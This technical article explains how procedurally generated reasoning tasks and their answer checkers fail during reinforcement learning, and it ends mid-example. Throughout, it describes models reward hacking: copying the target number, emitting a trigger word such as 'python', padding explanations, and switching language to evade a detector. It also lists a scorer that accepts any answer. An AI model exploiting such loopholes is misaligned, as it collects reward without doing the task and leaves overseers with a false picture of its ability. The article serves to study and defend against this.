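# Hardening generators and verifiers for procedurally generated reasoning tasks

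## Generators, verifiers and the ways a model can score without reasoning

Procedurally generated reasoning tasks are puzzles and exercises that a computer program writes on demand, such as sums, Sudoku grids, logic riddles and shortest routes through a maze. A second program marks the answers. AI developers train language models on these tasks because the supply of questions is almost unlimited and nobody has to grade the answers. They assume that a model with a high score has learned the reasoning the puzzles call for, but a model can also score well because the puzzles may follow a pattern that gives the answer away, or because the marking program may accept wrong answers. Hardening a task means finding and fixing these weaknesses in the two programs.

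### The parts of a task

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifiable environment as a triple E = (I, P, R). I is the input template, a prompt with blanks in it. P is the generator, a program that fills the blanks with parameters p, drawn from a distribution that depends on a whole number d, the difficulty. Each filled-in question is called an instance. R is the verifier (or checker), a program that takes p and the model's output and returns a number, the reward.

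The arithmetic game Countdown is a convenient example. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the player receives some source numbers and a target, and must write an expression that equals the target and uses each number exactly once. The player can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Oumi, a software library for training language models, includes a Countdown template that reads in part "Using the numbers {nums}, create an equation that equals {target}". If the generator fills the blanks with the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and the target 24, then `2*3*4`, `4*3*2` and `(2*4)*3` are all correct, but the only way to reach 24 is to multiply all three numbers together.

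The verifier can compare the output with a reference answer that the generator stored with the instance, or it can check the output against the rules of the puzzle. Zeng and colleagues use a comparison for sorting a list, where a sorting program supplies the only correct result. For Sudoku, their verifier checks the rows, columns and boxes, because a puzzle may have several valid solutions. Checking a solution is also often far easier than finding one. Their Sudoku generator starts from a completed grid and hides some cells, so neither the generator nor the verifier has to solve the puzzle.

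### Reasoning Gym and other collections

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) introduced a library of more than 100 generators with their verifiers, covering subjects including algebra, arithmetic, geometry, graphs, logic and games. Researchers at NVIDIA, Meta and Apple have built on it, according to its README.

A user requests instances by naming a task, a quantity and a seed, the number that starts the program's random draws. Asking for ten instances of `leg_counting` with seed 42 produces ten questions, the first of which asks how many legs a sea slug and a deer have in total. That question comes with its reference answer, 4, and a record of the animals drawn. The same seed and settings reproduce the same ten questions, and a new seed gives a new set. Parameters change the kind of question. For example, a higher `max_animals` allows longer lists. Stojanovski and colleagues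 distinguish difficulty parameters, such as the number of nodes in a graph, from structural ones, such as the depth of a proof, and stylistic ones, which change names and phrasing without changing the difficulty. Their easy setting for Countdown draws four to six numbers between 1 and 100 and a target between 100 and 999. The hard setting allows up to nine numbers.

The design followed three principles. A program must be able to verify answers to every task without human judgement. Solution spaces should be large, so that general strategies score higher than memorised ones and models have fewer opportunities for reward hacking, which is collecting reward without doing the task. Adjustable parameters should control difficulty.

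These aims are sensible, but they guarantee less than they seem to. Even when a program can check a task, the one in the library may do so incorrectly, and *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) later confirmed defects in some of Reasoning Gym's tasks. Some of the solution spaces are also small. The task `acre`, which is about which objects switch on a detector, has three possible answers: on, off and undetermined. The default version of `knights_knaves`, a riddle about truth-tellers and liars, has two islanders and therefore four possible answers, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

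Procedural generation cannot guarantee unique instances in every task, although Stojanovski and colleagues also write that it removes worries about memorisation by ensuring that no two instances are identical. Their prime factorisation task by default picks a number from 2 to 1,000, so there are at most 999 numbers to factorise and any 1,000 draws must include a repeat.

Other collections follow the same plan. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, cover 35 logic tasks, most of which have their own generator, verifier and difficulty settings, and run automated checks for correctness and solvability on the generated instances. Zeng and colleagues wrote the 400 environments in RLVE-Gym by hand. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) uses AI agents to synthesise close to a thousand task families. People can no longer read every verifier carefully at that scale, and the paper identifies reliable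 verification as the key difficulty.

### How training uses the score

Most of these collections are built for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts an instance, the verifier scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The training uses no worked solutions. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the field's "workhorse".

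GRPO begins by sampling a group of outputs for the same instance. Reasoning Gym's published example configuration asks for 8 and SynLogic's training runs used 16. The verifier then gives each output a reward. In SynLogic the reward is 1 if the output follows the required format and the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. Reasoning Gym gives 1.0 for a correct answer and adds up to 0.2 for formatting. Next the algorithm works out how each output did relative to its group, a quantity known as the advantage. As *RePO* (2025) sets it out, the advantage of output i is

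A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where r_i is the reward of that output, and the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards of the whole group. Training then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Two brakes keep each update small: a limit on how far one update can profit from changing a token's probability (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) gives the full objective, and in it every token of an output carries the same advantage. So careful working, a lucky guess and no working at all earn the same credit if the verifier accepts the final answer.

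If rewards are only 0 or 1 and the verifier accepts a share p of the group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each accepted output then has advantage √((1 − p)/p), and each rejected output has −√(p/(1 − p)). Training therefore pushes up the probability of each accepted output whenever the group contains at least one rejection, and the push is largest when acceptances are rare.

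### What happens when the checker accepts `24`

Suppose the Countdown verifier checks only that the expression evaluates to the target, 24. It accepts `2*3*4`, but it also accepts `24`, which uses none of the supplied numbers. The output `24` is a false positive, a wrong output that the verifier accepts.

The table gives the reward and advantage of each output in a group of eight, under a correct verifier and under the one that checks only the value. The group contains two copies of `2*3*4`, two of `24` and four of `2+3*4`, which equals 14.

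| Output | Copies | Correct verifier | Value-only verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2*3*4` | 2 | reward 1, advantage +1.73 | reward 1, advantage +1.00 |
| `24` | 2 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 | reward 1, advantage +1.00 |
| `2+3*4` | 4 | reward 0, advantage −0.58 | reward 0, advantage −1.00 |

Without the check, training reinforces `24` instead of discouraging it, and does so exactly as strongly as it reinforces the real solution. The real solution's advantage also shrinks, because its reward is now closer to the group average.

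The problem is worse on hard instances. If the model cannot yet find any solution and one output in eight happens to copy the target, that output gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. Copying the target works on every Countdown instance, and whether an error recurs like this or occurs at random matters a great deal for training. Once the model copies the target every time, all eight rewards in each group are equal and all the advantages are zero, so nothing in the training signal pushes the model back towards arithmetic. Zeng and colleagues discard such groups as uninformative.

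Automatic difficulty control doesn't help here. RLVE makes an environment harder once the model gets at least 90% of its outputs right at the current top level, and Reasoning Gym's curriculum experiment used a threshold of 70%. Both count an output as right if the verifier accepts it. Copying the target is no harder with nine numbers than with three, so the difficulty would rise even though the model did no arithmetic.

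The value-only checker is an illustration, and published Countdown verifiers do better. Oumi's verifier extracts every number from the expression and requires the list to match the supplied numbers exactly before it evaluates anything, so it rejects `24`. The verifier in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.countdown* also rejects `24`, but it only requires that each number appear at most once. This difference affects which instances have solutions. With 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 12, `3*4` is valid under PyTorch's rule, but there is no valid answer under Oumi's because no expression using all three numbers equals 12. If a generator were written for one rule and a verifier for the other, reading either one alone would not reveal the mismatch.

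Khalifa and colleagues use two rewards to distinguish the score from the task. The true reward is 1 only if the expression equals the target and the numbers pass the usage check. Training uses a separate proxy reward, which the model can exploit (in their case by tampering with the test file). They count an output as reward hacking when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. The true reward, which a correct verifier would give, is often called the oracle reward. Computing it takes little compute for Countdown, but not for many other tasks.

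### Faults of the generator and faults of the verifier

A verifier can also be too strict. If it compares the output's text with the stored reference answer `2*3*4`, it rejects the correct output `4*3*2`, which is a false negative. In a group where another output matched the stored text, `4*3*2` gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer, and the model learns to prefer one ordering for no mathematical reason. Loosening the comparison to fix this is a common source of false positives, so loosening or tightening it requires tests for both errors.

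Other faults are in the generator, and even a perfect verifier cannot fix them. The simplest is an instance with no solution, such as a target of 25 from the numbers 2, 3 and 4, which can make at most 24. With a correct verifier, such an instance only wastes computing time, because every output scores 0 and every advantage is zero. With the value-only verifier, it is harmful because only wrong answers such as `25` can earn a reward.

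A generator can also make its answers predictable. If it always sets the target by multiplying the source numbers, a model can write `2*3*4` without reading the target. The verifier rightly accepts this correct answer, but the model has used a shortcut, a way of scoring well without the reasoning the task is meant to require. Repeated instances allow another shortcut, because a model that has seen 2, 3, 4 and the target 24 many times in training can recall the answer. If the test set contains the same instance, the model's score will overstate how well it reasons.

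A wrong reference answer is a generator mistake that shows up as a verifier error. A checker that correctly compares outputs with the wrong answer rejects correct outputs and rewards those that reproduce the mistake.

The defences also divide into those for the generator and those for the verifier. For the generator, solvability and uniqueness checks discard instances that have no answer, or several when the task promises one. An independent solver computes the reference answer a second way. Balancing the answers and testing deliberately simple baseline programs help expose patterns that make reasoning unnecessary, and held-out instances help distinguish skill from memorisation. For the verifier, a strict format defines in advance which answers it will accept. Comparing its verdicts across equivalent instances reveals inconsistencies, and an adversarial audit searches for wrong outputs that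 it accepts. During training, a second checker, usually slower, can catch errors that the earlier tests missed.

It is not always obvious at first whether the generator or the scorer is at fault. The checklist from Sileo and colleagues starts with whether the prompt, the reference answer and the scorer agree. If strong models consistently disagree with the reference, a person has to confirm the contradiction before anyone decides which program to fix. Their library also runs quick automatic tests on every task, including checks that the reference answer gets full credit, that unrelated answers do not all pass, and that empty or malformed outputs do not crash the scorer. They warn that these tests cover only basic functioning. The value-only Countdown checker could pass all three. It gives `2*3*4` full credit, rejects an expression taken from an instance with a different target, and, with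 a few lines of error handling, does not crash on an empty string.

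## Which verifier errors a model learns to exploit

The value-only Countdown checker accepts the bare target number as an answer to every instance, so a model that finds this trick can use it every time. A checker that reverses one verdict in eight at random could have the same error rate on a given batch of outputs, but its errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a verifier error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on another feature of the question or output, such as a keyword, a format or the distance from the right answer. Random errors keep the same rate throughout training, but the rate of a systematic error can change because the model can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*,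 a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### How random errors scale the learning signal

Let FPR be the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the errors are random, a correct output earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong output earns FPR. The difference between them is

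J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves J unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct outputs then exceeds that of wrong outputs by J/σ.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct. With a perfect verifier, J is 1, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 2. A verifier with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% has a J of 0.7 and accepts 55% of outputs, so σ is about 0.50 and the gap is about 1.4, roughly 30% smaller than with the perfect verifier.

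To predict where training leads, Rad and colleagues treat it as a continuous process in which the share p of wrong outputs changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, the share of wrong outputs shrinks towards zero. At J = 0, correct and wrong outputs earn the same on average, and the model only drifts with the luck of sampling. If J is below zero, wrong outputs earn more and eventually take over. On this account, random errors that leave J above zero slow learning down without changing where it ends. At J = 0.5 the model needs about twice as many steps.

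Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training the language model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems while reversing unit-test verdicts at set rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with no reversals, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. These results match the predicted directions, but they give less support to the idea that all runs with J above zero would end at the same accuracy, since those runs stopped at different accuracies.

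False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. The formula suggests that this is because most outputs are wrong early in training, so a high FPR produces many undeserved rewards and makes σ large. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is about 1.6 with the false negatives and 0.7 with the false positives.

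Random errors can do more harm in real training than the formula predicts. If the training algorithm penalises drift from a reference model, training settles at a point that depends on J, so random errors also lower the final accuracy. The harm also depends on the model being trained. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

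J is a much less reliable guide to how well training will go once the model can change the error rate. If one in eight Countdown outputs copies the target and the other seven are also wrong, the value-only checker has an FPR of 1/8 and an FNR of 0. J is then 0.875, and by the formula, training should go almost as well as with a perfect checker. But the model copies the target more often as training continues, so the FPR climbs towards 1 and J falls towards 0.

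### Injecting errors into a checker for sums

Egashira and colleagues studied this process in a setting where they controlled every verifier error. They used Reasoning Gym's decimal chain sum task, which asks for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can judge every answer correctly, so they could train on a faulty verifier while also recording the oracle reward.

They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions and four outputs per question. They set the difficulty so that both models began with an oracle reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 under a correct verifier, which left a lot of room for errors to do harm. Each of the main runs added one fault to the correct verifier:

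- It reversed 20% or 50% of its verdicts at random, either on wrong outputs or on correct ones.
- It rejected correct answers that contained `\[`, the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula, or those that lacked it.
- It rejected correct answers written in English.
- It accepted wrong answers within a set relative error of the right one.
- It accepted any output that contained a particular word, either "Certainly" or "python".

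The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 fresh questions after training with some of these faults.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers containing `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
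| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With random errors or the rejection of `\[`, accuracy mostly lagged behind the clean run at first and then came close to it, but OLMo with 50% random false negatives was still well short of it when training stopped.

Even a very high false negative rate (FNR) may only delay learning if the model can learn to avoid the false negatives. The verifier that rejected English answers started with an FNR close to 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Changing style doesn't help if the verifier rejects every answer to some kind of question, because the model gets no useful signal from those questions.

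Accepting approximate answers caused a plateau, in which accuracy rises and then stalls below the clean result. The false positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every output earned a reward and the models had very little to learn from. The "Certainly" fault also caused a plateau, but the "python" fault caused a collapse. Qwen found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 86.2% of questions before training, but on only 4.0% after training with the "python" fault.

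The outputs show why the two words had such different effects. The model wrote "Certainly" and then did the sum properly, but with "python" it wrote Python-like code followed by an invented result. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum that equals 79.637.

The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters. It did not appear in every model, because a trigger cannot affect a model that never produces it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, and its learning curve resembled the clean one.

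### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To explain the difference between plateau and collapse, Egashira and colleagues introduce the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in S_t

S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each output would have under a correct verifier. In a group of four outputs, two of them correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger is a phrase that appears only in the two correct outputs, its conditional advantage is +1. The value is −1 if the phrase appears only in the two wrong outputs, and 0 if it appears in one correct output and one wrong one.

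They measured this quantity, and how often each trigger occurred, in 10,240 outputs sampled before training. They then trained OLMo separately with each of about 60 three-word phrases as the trigger for false positives. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the initial outputs. The following four phrases illustrate the results.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
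|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau. A model can write "add X to the result" and still do a sum correctly, so the false reward encourages a phrase that is compatible with the task. But once every output contains the phrase, the verifier no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

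Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, whether the model learned to exploit a phrase depended on how common it was at the start. The words "reason step by" come from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was initially less than half as common, and the model learned to answer correctly without it. The verifier accepted every output containing "Let me verify", so training never directly discouraged it. Presumably the phrase became rarer because correct outputs without it were increasing faster.

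How reliably a trigger works also affects whether models exploit it. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower than normal but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit it and learned almost as well as in the clean run. This is probably because correct answers always earned a reward, so doing the arithmetic earned more on average than using the trigger once the model was right more than half the time.

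This evidence comes from one task and mostly from single runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports on 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Models that used a loophole more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of their outputs used it. They reached that point sooner when training used more outputs per question or presented easy questions before hard ones, and even repeated runs with identical settings differed. A count of false positives before training can therefore identify a risk, but it cannot predict when exploitation will become common.

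Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for errors to gain on correct answers. They divide outputs into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every correct output. For each group, s is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the logarithm of that group's probability. If q is the share of wrong answers among accepted outputs, q grows when

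(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when moving from rejected outputs towards correct ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common.

Moya and colleagues also tested this with a language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on equal shares of correct answers and copied hints, then trained it with GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct.

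### Why a narrower tolerance did more harm

A verifier with a lower initial FPR can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues modified the verifier that accepted approximate answers, keeping only the half of its tolerance range above or below the right answer. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, so its initial FPR was lower. The FPR then rose to nearly 1 with both versions, but the one-sided tolerance left the models less accurate, and the effect was especially strong in OLMo.

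Suppose the right answer is 100. A symmetric tolerance of 10% accepts anything from 90 to 110, so a model that makes small errors is safest aiming for 100. If a one-sided tolerance accepts only 100 to 110, a model that aims for 100 loses its reward whenever it falls below, so it does better by aiming for 105. The one-sided tolerance is narrower, but it encourages the model to overestimate consistently, whereas the symmetric one only stops rewarding extra precision.

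Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task where they could score every explanation exactly. One faulty verifier rewarded explanations that cited enough relevant factors but did not penalise irrelevant ones, so the model learned to cite almost everything. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another verifier, whose rulebook was missing one rule, gave many explanations the wrong score but usually ranked them in the right order, and the model did about as well as with the exact verifier. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so a mistake that affects them all equally does little harm.

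However, random errors were not always mild in this setting. When the verifier misread each factor with 30% probability, the true score ended at 0.641, lower than with the verifier that rewarded padding. Arunkumar and colleagues also repeated the padding experiment in ten further training runs, using different software and varying the model and settings. The true score always ended lower than with the exact verifier, but the gap was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Inspecting a verifier in advance may therefore show which kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it will be.

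### Leaky tests that raised the reward and little else

These researchers all built the errors into their verifiers deliberately. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks. Its original test suites have about three tests per task and accept some wrong programs. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

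Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks under two conditions. In the leaky condition, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests. In the hardened condition, it had to pass the extra tests instead. The conditions were otherwise identical, with five random seeds and 400 steps each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, recording the analysis and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 percentage points, before the results existed.

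The leaky tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the hardened suite. On 292 held-out tasks scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the hardened suite were only 0.20 points ahead of those trained on the leaky tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. False positives made up about 15% of the rewarded outputs both early and late in training. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong programs. The others failed the extra tests for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs and time limits.

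The errors also seem to predate the training, since untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong results on most of the tasks Zhang checked for this. Runs of 800 steps with two other model families showed no growth in exploitation, although for one family the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

These false positives are systematic, since the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. Zhang notes that the leaky suite still separates right programs from wrong ones on average, so J is above zero and the theory predicts no takeover. A positive J cannot be the whole explanation, because J was also above zero at the start of the "python" runs that collapsed.

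A better explanation is that a model learns to exploit an error when a single trick works on many problems. Python-like code earned a reward on every sum. A wrong program that passes three tests for one MBPP task usually earns nothing on the next, so training has no common behaviour to strengthen. Even within the task that produced the most wrong programs, the 55 that Zhang confirmed all differed from one another.

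Harm would also have been harder to detect in Zhang's experiment. Both conditions improved accuracy on held-out MBPP tasks by less than three points, so stalled learning would have lowered the final accuracy by a few points at most. In the decimal-sum task, clean training raised accuracy from about 20% to around 90%. Zhang's models were small and the runs short, so the result provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would find a trick that works across many test suites.

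Verifier errors in procedurally generated tasks are usually more like the injected errors than the errors in MBPP. One verifier scores every instance a generator can produce, so a single fault can recur across thousands of instances, as when a Countdown verifier accepts a copy of the target. An isolated wrong reference answer is more like a leaky MBPP test, unless a generator bug makes many reference answers wrong in the same predictable way.

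### How to judge a defence

The wider literature also distinguishes between errors a model can trigger repeatedly and errors it cannot. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error determines the kind of outcome, and its rate determines how severe that outcome is. In one experiment they describe, a language model acting as the verifier could wrongly accept responses because of stock opening phrases, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Errors that models could not exploit generally slowed learning or reduced accuracy gradually.

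False negatives still do some harm. In a study of natural false negatives in the same review, repairing them raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. But a defence that turns an exploitable false positive into an occasional false negative is often worthwhile.

There is much less evidence about defences than about how models exploit verifier errors. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. These defences included scoring answers on equivalent versions of a puzzle and alternating the faulty verifier with a correct one. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

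One of the seven also shows why a successful patch needs further testing. After researchers fine-tuned a judge model to reject the strings it had wrongly accepted, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses seen with the original judge no longer occurred. But a new search still found strings that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

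Developers cannot find such errors from the training log alone. Moya and colleagues prove that a log of prompts, outputs and rewards looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Developers need separate information about correctness, such as a better checker's verdicts on a sample of accepted outputs.

Defences should be judged by whether they remove errors that the model can find and repeat. The average error rate is a poor way to compare them, even when it is known. Suppose a parsing bug makes a Countdown checker reject one in twenty correct answers, and the checker also wrongly accepts the target number by itself, which the model currently writes once in a thousand outputs. Fixing the parser would lower the average error rate far more, but training can spread only the second error to every instance.

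## Defects found in released task libraries

Researchers deliberately introduced most of the verifier errors described so far, but released libraries also contain unintentional ones. Sileo and colleagues, who wrote Reasoning Core, audited two other libraries, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, and published the results in August 2026. They confirmed major defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. All of these defects occur with the default settings.

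### How the audit worked

Sileo and colleagues looked for disagreements between the puzzle, the prompt, the stored answer and the scorer in five steps:

1. A language model helped them review the source code.
2. A small language model answered sampled instances at the lowest difficulties, and the auditors flagged answers that scored below 1.
3. They adjudicated the suspected defects, deciding in each case whether the task was really at fault.
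4. A person reproduced the defect before it counted as confirmed.
5. Regression tests, which rerun a known failure automatically, guard against a repaired fault coming back.

The low difficulty matters because a low score can come from the model's mistakes or from defects in the task. Suppose 50 of 1,000 instances have wrong reference answers. If the instances are easy enough that the model solves 95% of them, it will disagree with almost all of those 50 answers and make about 48 mistakes on the other 950 instances, so about half of the disagreements point to real defects. If the instances are so hard that the model solves only 30%, it makes about 665 mistakes on the sound ones, and only about 7% of the disagreements point to real defects. However, this step can miss defects that appear only in larger or more complicated instances.

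Human confirmation matters because language models also report defects that don't exist. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a paper on synthetic websites for training AI agents, compared methods on a set of audited defects. Rule-based checks were usually right when they reported a defect, but missed many. A single pass by a language model found more defects but also made more false repairs.

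### What the auditors confirmed

The table groups the defects roughly as Sileo and colleagues do.

| Kind of defect | Reasoning Gym | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scoring | `game_of_life_halting`, `intermediate_integration`, `boxnet`, `tsumego` | outside the criteria |
| Wrong or incomplete reference answer | `mahjong_puzzle`, `syllogism`, `family_relationships`, `calendar_arithmetic`, `time_intervals`, `aiw`, `simple_geometry`, `rectangle_count` | `star_placement_puzzle`, `futoshiki`, `object_properties`, `calcudoko`, `time_sequence`, `operation`, `boolean_expressions`, `minesweeper` |
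| Prompt and implementation disagree | `power_function` | `word_sorting_mistake` |

For SynLogic, the criteria covered only the generated problems and their answers, so its scorers may have unlisted faults. The counts for both libraries also exclude tasks that have several valid answers but store only one.

Some defects fit more than one row. In `calendar_arithmetic`, for example, the period in a business-day question can run into the next year, but the prompt prints the starting year for both dates. The reference answer is then wrong for the question as printed, because the prompt doesn't match the code.

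### A scorer that accepts any answer

The clearest scoring fault is in `game_of_life_halting`. The task is to decide whether a grid in the Game of Life, where cells live or die according to fixed rules, will halt within a certain number of steps. The reference answer is the text `True` or `False`.

Before comparing the model's answer with the reference, the scorer converts both with Python's `bool` function, which returns false for an empty string and true for any other, including the string `False`. The reference therefore always becomes true, and any non-empty answer, such as `True`, `False` or `banana`, earns full credit.

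J is 0 whenever the model writes something, so the task doesn't reward working out whether the grid halts.

Training on it can still change the model if the run also rewards formatting, as Reasoning Gym's example configuration does. Suppose all eight outputs score 1.0 for their answers, and six also earn the full formatting bonus of 0.2. The rewards are then 1.2 and 1.0, and the advantages, which come entirely from formatting, are +0.58 and −1.73. GRPO would give the same advantages if six answers were right and two were wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward.

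A simple test that Reasoning Core runs on its own tasks, scoring unrelated answers, would have caught this fault. The quickstart example from Stojanovski and colleagues checks that the stored answer scores 1.0, but a scorer that accepts every answer also passes that check.

A model could exploit the fault in `boxnet` more actively. The task asks for a plan in which several agents move coloured boxes to matching targets, and the prompt requires the plan to be efficient and free of conflicts. The scorer carries out the actions one at a time, silently skips invalid ones and ignores conflicts between simultaneous moves. The reward depends only on the share of boxes that disappear from the grid, so a long plan full of invalid moves can earn as much as a short, legal one. Careless planning would be rewarded on many instances, as the "python" trigger was.

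The other two scoring faults can make the reference answer meaningless. In `intermediate_integration`, the scorer can accept an integral that the program never evaluated. In `tsumego`, a puzzle about capturing stones in the board game Go, the generator sets up a capturing move and then adds a decoy stone at random. It checks that the planned move is still legal, but not that it still captures anything. The scorer accepts only that move, so it can reward a move that captures nothing and reject the best one.

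### SynLogic puzzles that contradict their own solutions

Futoshiki is a number puzzle on a square grid. Each row and column must contain every number once, and the numbers must obey the inequality signs between some neighbouring cells. SynLogic's generator fills a grid correctly and then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers on either side.

Each sign therefore has a one-in-two chance of contradicting the stored solution. With the default four signs, the chance that the solution obeys all of them is

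(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%

About 94% of the stored solutions break a rule printed in the puzzle. This share rises with the number of signs, and with eight signs, only about 0.4% of the stored solutions would be valid.

The effect on training depends on the verifier. If it compares answers with the stored grid, in most instances a model can earn the reward only by breaking the printed rules. If it checks the rules instead, a model can earn the reward whenever another grid fits all the clues.

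The star placement puzzle has a simpler fault. Its rules forbid stars from touching, even diagonally, but the code for the default four-by-four grid uses one fixed layout with stars at (2, 1) and (3, 2), which are diagonal neighbours. Liu and colleagues built automated checks into SynLogic, and this generator has a function that checks placements, but the default code returns its layout without calling that function.

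In `calcudoko`, a number puzzle, some clues give the result of dividing one cell by another. The generator rounds the result down, so cells containing 3 and 2 can produce the clue `1÷`, although neither 3/2 nor 2/3 equals 1.

The Minesweeper task has a subtler problem, because the cells listed in its reference answers are often correct but the list can be incomplete. Each revealed number gives the count of mines in neighbouring cells, and the prompt asks for every hidden cell that must be a mine. The generator uses only one rule to find them. If the number of mines still missing around a revealed cell equals its number of hidden neighbours, all those neighbours are mines.

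This rule misses mines that a player can find by combining clues. For example, suppose three hidden cells lie in a row directly above the numbers 1, 2 and 1, with no other hidden cells nearby. The outer numbers each have two hidden neighbours and the 2 has three, so the rule finds nothing. But the left-hand 1 means that the first two cells contain exactly one mine, so the 2's other mine must be in the third cell. The first cell is also a mine, by the same reasoning from the right.

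If the rule finds a mine elsewhere on the board, the generator accepts the instance and stores an incomplete answer. A model that reasons further than the generator then gives an answer that differs from the reference. A verifier that requires an exact match rejects that correct answer, so the false negatives affect the outputs that show the best reasoning.

### Wrong answers that follow a rule

Many of the wrong reference answers in Reasoning Gym also follow a pattern. The `syllogism` task asks whether a conclusion follows from two premises. One requirement of a valid syllogism is that at least one premise must cover every member of the class that links the two premises. The task's validity checker leaves this requirement out. Consider the following argument:

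All cats are animals. All dogs are animals. Therefore all cats are dogs.

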